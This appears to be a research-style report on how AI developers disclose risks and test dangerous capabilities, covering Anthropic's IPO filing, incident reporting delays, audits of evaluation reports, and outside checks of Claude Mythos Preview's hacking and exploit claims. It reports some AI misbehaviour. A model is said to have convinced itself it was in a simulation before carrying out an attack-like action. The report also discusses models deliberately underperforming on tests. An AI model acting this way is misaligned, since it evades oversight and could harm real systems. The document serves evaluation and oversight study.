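American securities law gives companies a strong reason to warn about almost everything. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, shareholders can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the company had to disclose. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company that described a risk in advance can answer that it warned them.

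Suppose drafting one more warning costs $10,000, and leaving it out would cost $50 million in a lawsuit if the event occurred. The warning is worth including whenever the chance of the event exceeds 1 in 5,000. A company that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and one that puts it at 1 in 4 will both include it, so readers can't tell the two apart by how many warnings they include.

SEC staff may also ask a company to expand its discussion of risks while privately reviewing its drafts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing, though not every change to such drafts comes from the SEC. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

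Many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover risks other than catastrophe. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists warnings that a training run may fail, that larger rivals may outbid the company for computing power, and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Other warnings concern a legal dispute with the Pentagon and local opposition to data centres.

Both companies faced the same rules, so the law alone can't explain why Anthropic wrote more than twice as many pages as SpaceX. Anthropic may have had more cautious lawyers, or it may have had more to warn about, since it depends on AI for nearly all its revenue while SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses. Anthropic may also be more worried about AI, but the page count doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

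Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Anthropic largely did. It warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. But it also kept the word "existential" rather than describing the risks in purely financial terms.

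The wording of a warning is more informative than its length. American courts have sometimes found it misleading for a company to warn that something may happen when it already has. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to write that people "have" got around its safeguards, even though saying only that they "may" would have sounded better. Such admissions about the past carry more weight than warnings about what advanced AI could someday do.

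Promises also carry legal risk, since shareholders may sue if the company breaks them. This complicates another of Mowshowitz's criticisms, that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He read the filing as saying that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had told the public much the same in Amodei's September plan, which committed the company only to admitting the evaluators.

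### The amendments and the first day of trading

Anthropic amended the prospectus twice in the weeks after the public filing. On 2 November it added third-quarter results and most of the missing financial figures. In the second amendment, on 10 November, it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share and told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. That finding covered the company's overall progress, while the one in the system card a day earlier covered only Mythos 5.2. On 18 November the company priced the shares at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It sold about 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion.

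The higher price can't show how much the claim about AI research was worth to Anthropic, or whether investors read it as a boast or a warning. Investors had also just received new revenue figures, and NBC attributed a rise in the wider market on the first day of trading to relief in AI stocks.

Amodei made a firmer promise after the sale. On 19 November, the first day of trading, he wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He did not make these commitments conditional on what rivals did. In October, by contrast, Anthropic had told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors",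 according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

A cynical explanation is that Anthropic waited until it had the money before promising to spend it on caution. Its lawyers may equally have kept an open-ended promise out of a document that shareholders could sue over. Anthropic later delayed training its next model, which suggests that the promise had some substance. Investors who bought at $83 had at least read that safety might slow the company's growth.

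In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei put more weight on human control over the outcome. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that how large the risk is depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is compatible with his estimate of 10% to 25%, which could be a forecast of how well people will choose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

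### What governments learn, and when

The timing of a disclosure to a government can matter as much as its tone. In August 2026, OpenAI learned of a June incident involving access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks after the incident.

That delay may reflect two different failures. OpenAI didn't know about the incident until August, so the first part reflects weak monitoring. The company then took at least ten days, and perhaps almost six weeks, to tell the government, though it may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened. But on 1 September, before it had told the government about an incident affecting the government's own systems, OpenAI publicly declared that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber ability.

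Anthropic was also late to discover hacking incidents during its own tests, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, that recounts what the company told him. The earliest took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One model, Mythos 5, concluded that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

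These details are more damaging than a rating of "low", and Anthropic supplied them in answer to a congressman's questions. They are also relevant to the August report's argument that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. The report covered events up to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began the review to look for the incidents.

### Differences between companies

After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also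 expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the exception. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He also said Meta had held back its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

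Competitive position might explain the contrast. Alberto argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. A slowdown could protect their lead, while a company further behind, such as Meta, would have more to lose. But Musk backed a slowdown even though his company is also behind.

A company's public tone is also a poor guide to how carefully it tests its models. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, xAI scored slightly worse than Meta for risk assessment, although xAI's leader endorsed pacing and Meta's leader doubted the need for it.

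## Audits and re-tests of published evaluation reports

Outsiders can check how carefully a developer tests its models by auditing its published reports to see whether the conclusions follow from the results. They can also run the tests again to see whether the results change when someone else does the setup.

### Strong results, reassuring conclusions

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, reviewed the tests for dangerous capabilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He mainly complained that the companies called models safe without explaining how the scores supported this. OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI still concluded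 that o3 fell just short of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't say what scores would have changed that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps between other evaluation results and the safety conclusions developers drew from them. OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they didn't do well enough in professional-level hacking contests, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of those challenges without internet access. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which it treated as possibly dangerous, but the weaker model could still be dangerous. Anthropic also reused a set of biology questions for Claude 4 without repeating its warning, made about an earlier model, that the questions had become too easy to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman did accept that Google's hacking scores were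 low enough to support its conclusion.

This criticism is now partly out of date. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and began to rely on safeguards instead. We would expect this change if the earlier verdicts had understated the models' abilities, but newer models were also stronger, so it doesn't prove that those verdicts were wrong.

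### Audits with a scoring sheet

Stein-Perlman chose his own examples, whereas Reed and colleagues used a fixed checklist in October 2025 to audit the same three companies' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist came from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that has 28 criteria. The comparison counted 23 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, resolved disagreements with the third author, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini report.

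For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company supplied some of the required detail, and for eight of those, at least one supplied all of it. No company came close to this combined total on its own. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

None of the companies met the other seven criteria, such as providing sample questions and a full account of elicitation. Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but a reader can't tell whether the questions require planning or only the recall of facts. The missing elicitation details matter most for judging bias, because outsiders need them to estimate how far a score falls short of the model's true ability.

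Companies can have good reasons for these omissions, since the details might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that such developers give the full details to an independent party, which could then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. The audit is limited because all three auditors had helped write STREAM and they applied it to reports published before the standard existed. They also thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

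In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, from 0 to 2 on each of nine items. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30) and the scope of the tests (1.25). They scored lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes who chose and paid the testers, and on testers' access and resources (0.35). Scores varied widely even within one company, with Google's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

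These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report gets full marks on the review item if it says that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. The seven reports by outside testers average just under 1, and the thirteen by developers average about 0.8. Outside testers have no model to sell but left out much of the same information, so developers' self-interest probably doesn't explain most of the omissions. But outside testers depend on developers for access, which may discourage them from describing the terms they work under.

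Safety claims also seem harder to check than other claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. It found good support for 38.1% of all the claims but only 26.3% of the safety claims. The sample didn't consist of frontier developers' system cards, so the percentages don't carry over to them.

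### Results before and after safeguards

A model can score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused to answer. The difference matters because anyone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the model's weights gets whatever knowledge the model has. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards and publish both results.

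At the time, only OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards, for its model o1. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but none for the versions with safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta had published only a vague assurance that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1. Publishing only the results without safeguards can exaggerate the danger of the product people can use, while publishing only those with safeguards can understate what the model can do.

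Bowen and colleagues tested their proposal on four models. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
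| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous when judged only on knowledge, while o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged only on refusals, although a thief would learn far more from o1. These models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues chose their cut-offs for concern only as an illustration. The exercise supports publishing both numbers but does not establish whether any of the four models is safe.

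### What had improved by mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's summer index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, has the most detailed recent comparison of how developers run their tests for dangerous capabilities. By that date, all five American companies in the index had reported using some form of elicitation. The table gives examples.

| Developer and model | Extra attempts or computing | Tools | Version with fewer or no refusals |
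|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Longer reasoning in most weapons tests | Biology and search tools | Yes, for weapons and AI research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Best of 12 attempts in hacking contests, best of 4 in a protein test | Hacking software; a computer and browser for biology | Yes, supplied to outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think, a mode with longer reasoning | Command line and code | None listed |
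| Meta, Muse Spark | Up to 30 attempts in a hacking test, up to 10 in some weapons tests | Command line, code and biology software | Yes, for weapons and manipulation |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None listed | None listed | Yes |

The index found no account of elicitation at all for the latest models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

Some developers also made their results easier to interpret. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD-level scientists on two tests of laboratory protocols. It set numerical limits in advance for the biology tests most relevant to its Critical level, which partly clarifies which results it would find alarming. Google now says whether a model has reached an "alert threshold", which it sets below the level of real concern.

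The institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its own tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute's evidence for better testing comes mostly from the developers' own descriptions of their tests, which the institute couldn't verify.

### How a set-up can lower a score

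Some of the clearest evidence of weak elicitation comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's solution. On part of the set, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 (an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.24 for the next model, Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. METR's score was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's for the same model, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

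Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, without explaining why. Some of the gap could come from different rules for counting attempts and some from better tools or prompts. If METR's method was sound, its higher figure is the better estimate of what the model could do, because a tester can't bring out ability that a model lacks. A reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have thought the model could get about a fifth of the way to an expert's solution, rather than about halfway.

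The rule for counting attempts can alone change a score dramatically. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Google made this correction itself, so it seems unlikely that it was trying to hide the model's ability.

A simple example shows why attempts matter so much. Suppose a model solves 15% of the tasks in a test when it gets one attempt at each. The testers then allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If every task has the same 15% chance and the attempts are independent, the expected score is:

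1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

So the score rises from 15% to 80%. But a reader can't convert one kind of score into the other without knowing how the success rate varies between tasks. The average success rate on a single attempt is 15% in every row below.

| Chance of success on one attempt | Score with one attempt | Score with ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on every task | 15% | 80% |
| 30% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 15% | 49% |
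| 100% on 15% of the tasks, zero on the rest | 15% | 15% |

Which score is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, so the score with ten attempts is often more realistic for AI research and hacking. Someone given ten different laboratory protocols might need weeks to find out that one had failed. If they picked one at random, their chance of success would still be 15%.

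Even auditors can mix up the two kinds of score. One part of the Future of Life Institute's index describes Anthropic's result on Cybench, a hacking test, as the best of ten attempts. Another part describes it as the success rate of a single attempt, measured over ten trials. The two scores differ little for Claude Opus 4.7, which the index lists at 96%, but for a weaker model the gap could be as large as the one in the first row of the table.

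### How a set-up can raise a score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%, TechCrunch reported that month.

Epoch suggested several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The public o3 also wasn't the same model that OpenAI had demonstrated in December. The first figure may have been an accurate account of what OpenAI achieved internally, but it was a poor forecast of what customers would get. Even the same model can get two very different scores without either being false. For example, a hypothetical model might score 60% on a puzzle test with the standard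 software that the organisers give every developer, and 95% with software that its own developer designed to help it keep track of long tasks. Quoting the 95% next to a rival's standard score would overstate the model's lead. But if the developer's software contained no hints about the answers, the model really could solve 95% of the puzzles with it. If the test measured a dangerous ability, 95% would be the figure to worry about, since a malicious user would choose the better set-up.

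### Do danger tests get thinner set-ups?

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath results suggest that developers might use generous set-ups for the benchmarks that advertise a new model and limited ones for tests of whether it is dangerous. They also have an incentive to do so. OpenAI's treatment of o3 partly fits this pattern. The company's presenters said that the 25% in mathematics came from using a great deal of computing power, whereas in 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI gave its models only one attempt at AI research tasks in danger tests. Anthropic did the same, although it had earlier planned to allow ten.

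This is weak evidence for a general rule. The mathematics result came from an earlier version of o3, and the two kinds of test differ in many other ways. Stein-Perlman also acknowledged that he had picked out bad examples, because the companies hadn't published enough for a systematic comparison.

The 2026 evidence fits the pattern less well. Meta allowed thirty attempts at a hacking problem, which is not a thin set-up. Google used its Deep Think mode in danger tests across all its risk areas and reported results with and without it. In the hacking tests, the model did significantly worse with Deep Think, so a set-up that looks generous can even lower a score.

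Some tests of dangerous capabilities were still limited. Anthropic ran its hacking tests of Opus 4.7 at default effort and without extended thinking, although the model could use a separate tool to reason between steps. Google left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they needed internet access. Meta ran its most sensitive chemical and biological tests on isolated computers without outside tools, and described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

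On balance, the hypothesis fits some of the tests from spring 2025 but hasn't held up as a description of the whole industry. A proper test would compare the attempts, computing power and staff time that a developer used for a model's launch benchmarks with those it used for the same model's danger tests. The published audits don't include those figures. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, lists other details that such a comparison would need, including the exact version of the model, its reasoning mode, the prompts and the tools.

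### Innocent reasons for a low score

A developer may run limited tests simply because thorough ones are expensive. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, and a single attempt at a research task can run for hours. Time is also short before a release, and experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues described a conflict between thorough evaluation and commercial pressure to deploy quickly. Even if a rushed team is honest, the company is responsible for the resulting understatement because it sets the release date.

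A launch benchmark shows what a model can do at its best, while a danger test often tracks how much has changed since the previous model. Tracking change requires testers to keep the same set-up, even after they have learned how to get higher scores. Anthropic kept the hacking tests it had used for Claude Mythos Preview so that it could compare Opus 4.7 with that model.

Sometimes more elicitation couldn't change a developer's decision about safeguards. Meta's limited tests of Muse Spark produced scores high enough that the company couldn't rule out a serious chemical or biological risk, so it added safeguards. Better tools might have raised the scores further, but Meta already had enough reason to add safeguards.

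A developer can also report exactly what it observed and still understate a model's ability, if the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. This is reporting bias only if the developer suspects the problem and leaves it out. Google ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in all its tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had the outside group Apollo Research look for it in GPT-5.5, but these checks can miss it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists better ways of inferring "rare or suppressed system capabilities" among the research the field still needs.

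Developers can also weaken a model on purpose. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability. A low hacking score then accurately describes the version customers use, but someone who obtained the weights might be able to restore the ability with further training.

### Why the overall gap is unknown

Audits and re-tests reveal little about intent. A developer might give a model only one attempt at each task because a manager wanted a low score or because an engineer ran out of money, and the published results would look the same. Internal messages or staff testimony might show which reason applied, but auditors who work from published documents don't normally have either.

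The published cases aren't a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate the average gap between what developers report and what their models can do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on the abilities of particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers. The three without company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The list includes no model from Google, Meta or xAI. If the companies that cooperate also test more carefully, re-tests of their models will make the industry's gap look smaller than it is.

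Critics, on the other hand, have more reason to publicise a re-test that contradicts a developer's figure than one that confirms it. The jump from 0.21 to 0.51 is memorable partly because it is large. Selective publicity would make the typical gap look bigger than it is, and the published record doesn't show which of the two effects is stronger.

Even perfect elicitation would leave some uncertainty about how dangerous a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

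## Cyber claims checked by outside testers

Outsiders can check a model's hacking ability more easily than most dangerous abilities, because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. The best-documented claim by a developer that its model is dangerous concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations. By that Friday, according to Mashable, CNBC was reporting that the Federal Reserve chairman and the Treasury secretary had called bank chief executives to an emergency meeting about the model.

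Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it did not require the company to hold the model back. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, confirms this. Anthropic could call the model dangerous without taking on new duties, so it had less reason than OpenAI to understate what its model could do.

### What Anthropic claimed

An attacker needs to be skilled at finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in a program) and at building exploits, which use those weaknesses to make the program do something its owner forbids. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both skills.

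Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. They said they had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without formal security training had also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

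Most of this was impossible to check in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could safely describe very few of them. For some of the others, it published cryptographic fingerprints of the relevant documents. These would later let readers confirm that Anthropic already had the documents, but not that the flaws were serious.

### Thousands of flaws and 198 reviews

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews. It grouped the announcement with other alarming ones from Anthropic, including a disputed 2025 report of AI-run espionage. In the 198 reviews, outside contractors matched the model's severity rating 89% of the time and came within one level of it 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these reviews, but said they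 were "unable to state with certainty" that the remaining flaws were severe.

Anthropic's sample of 198 wasn't random, because the company sent human reviewers the findings that already looked most severe. The model may have been less reliable about the rest. The sample size is less of a concern, since the margin of error on 89% would be only about four percentage points if the sample were random.

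The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of Anthropic, later went through the company's updated count. The model had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 90.6%, or nearly 1,600, were real. If the same rate held for the whole severe group, about 5,600 would be real, though some might be less serious than the model rated them. The claim of thousands, unproven in April, now looks plausible.

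*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the same blog, criticises the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card for giving no count of previously unknown flaws and no false-positive rate. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf also objected to missing evidence. The criticism seems fair to us, since the most widely quoted figure about the model's danger appeared in Anthropic's announcements but not in the system card. But the sceptics made mistakes too. Tom's Hardware wrote that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux, whereas Anthropic's post describes working exploits that gave a local user more control over a Linux machine.

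### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether small or cheap models could find the same flaws as Mythos. Fort works at AISLE, a company with a rival system for finding flaws. He gave eight models a function from the operating system FreeBSD that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem.

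But Fort had already done much of the searching by choosing the function. After a reader challenged him, he also gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter a great deal when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. If a model flags all ten, but also one in ten of the 9,990 sound functions, it raises 999 false alarms, and only about 1% of its warnings are real. Fort answers that a well-designed system around the model can filter these out, and AISLE says that its system has found more than 180 externally validated flaws since mid-2025. In a discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he argued that Mythos should be compared with this record rather than with the small-model experiment.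 That is reasonable, but the record comes from a specialist company's whole system, so it can't show what a cheap model does alone.

The computer scientist Cal Newport counted the experiment twice in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, once under Fort's name and once as a separate finding by the head of Hugging Face. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the head of Hugging Face had only been repeating Fort's finding. Newport had better evidence in Anthropic's own earlier statement that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 unknown flaws, which showed that finding them was not a new ability in April 2026.

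Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test for Mythos Preview. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to the model, but someone else used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report. Stenberg writes, on the blog page that opens with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

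Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. This makes curl a poor guide to what Mythos Preview would find in neglected software. It is better evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with earlier tools, which had evidently left it little to find. Stenberg doesn't think AI bug-finding in general is hype. By late May, security researchers, who now use AI extensively, were sending his project more than one report a day, and it had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities pending for its next release.

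Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most thorough public synthesis, looked for an industry-wide effect by counting the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The spike coincided with the model's release, but also with a surge in spending, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. An organisation that searched its code several times as hard with an older model might also have found several times as many flaws.

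Mythos Preview is clearly very good at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared it to an elite security researcher, although Mozilla was one of the partners with free credits. It has not been shown to be a leap over earlier models. Epoch AI thinks its advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, partly because it can check whether a flaw is real by building an exploit.

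### Building working attacks

The evidence for a leap in building exploits is much stronger. Even Fort found that the small models didn't reproduce the most inventive step in the FreeBSD attack, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* acknowledged that tests like Fort's didn't rule out an advantage for Mythos in building exploits. Four tests designed outside Anthropic also suggest such a leap.

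| Test and its makers | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Other models | Who ran Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd) | Running any code in a browser's JavaScript engine, with standard defences on | 21 of 41 flaws | None with the standard set-up; one managed 2 with its own software | Anthropic; the makers verified the results |
| ExploitGym (UC Berkeley and others) | Running forbidden code through a given flaw within two hours, defences off | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 | Anthropic |
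| CyScenarioBench (Irregular, a security firm) | Completing an attack from start to finish | 29.2% of runs | Opus 4.8: 16.6% | Anthropic reported the figure |
| The Last Ones (UK AI Security Institute) | Taking over a simulated company network | 3 of 10 runs | Opus 4.6: none | The institute |

Outsiders designed all four tests, but only the UK institute is known to have run the model entirely on its own. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Claude trials for ExploitBench and the Mythos Preview trials for ExploitGym. This probably matters less than it would for a written test, because ExploitBench checks each exploit automatically and its makers received the full transcripts. Extra effort by Anthropic couldn't make a broken exploit work, though it could widen the gap between Anthropic's models and their rivals.

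ExploitBench also answers an early objection from the security researcher Philo Groves, repeated by Newport, that the attack on Firefox worked only with common defences turned off. The ExploitGym score looks low partly because many of the software flaws it includes can't yield an exploit of the required kind. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% can. Epoch AI assumed 65%, which raises Mythos Preview's success rate from 17% to 27%.

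Anthropic's own Firefox result calls for more caution. With all the flaws included, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 72.4% of attempts. According to *Firefox 147*, another page of the system card summary, the rate falls to 4.4% without the two easiest flaws. The model still made at least some progress in 85.2% of those attempts, against 7.6% for Opus 4.6. It could therefore make progress on a range of flaws, but nearly all its full exploits depended on two of them. Taking the 181 successes as a sign of breadth would overstate what the model could do.

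Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in months is uncertain, but it also did far better on the newest and hardest tests. Anthropic's own test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money, was among the benchmarks that raised Mythos Preview's score most. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the UK simulations also raised it a lot, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's test.

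We therefore think the outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim about exploits, but the company's claim about novices rests on an anecdote. Anthropic's engineers may lack security training, but they know how to write software, and they work with the people who test the model. Nobody compared them with similar engineers who didn't have the model.

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* quotes Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology as saying that many cybersecurity professors considered the Mythos announcement "pretty much more of the same". That view fits the evidence on finding flaws better than the evidence on exploits. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that restricting access was "really necessary" and that he expected freely downloadable models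 to catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

### Two versions with one name

Some of the dispute came from confusion over which version of Mythos Preview people were discussing. Several testers had used an early version, taken from partway through development, that was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version in April. Commentators who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were right only about the early version.

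The choice of benchmark also hid the difference. Newport cited a rise on CyberGym, an established test, from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview, and called it solid incremental progress. Epoch AI identifies problems with CyberGym that put its practical ceiling at 95% or lower. When two strong models both approach a ceiling, their scores can't show how far apart they are. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only after the April announcement, so the early sceptics couldn't use them.

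The error ran in the opposite direction from the one with o3's mathematics score, because early outside tests understated what Anthropic's partners had received.

### A simulated company without guards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* comes closest to showing what the model could do to a real target. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment.

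The later version finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, up from three, and Epoch AI notes that it finished Cooling Tower in three of 10. The rise on The Last Ones proves little on its own, because with so few attempts two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, since no other model had completed that simulation.

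These tests could overestimate or underestimate what the model can do. The institute capped the model's computing budget, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap, so an attacker who used more computing might get further. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

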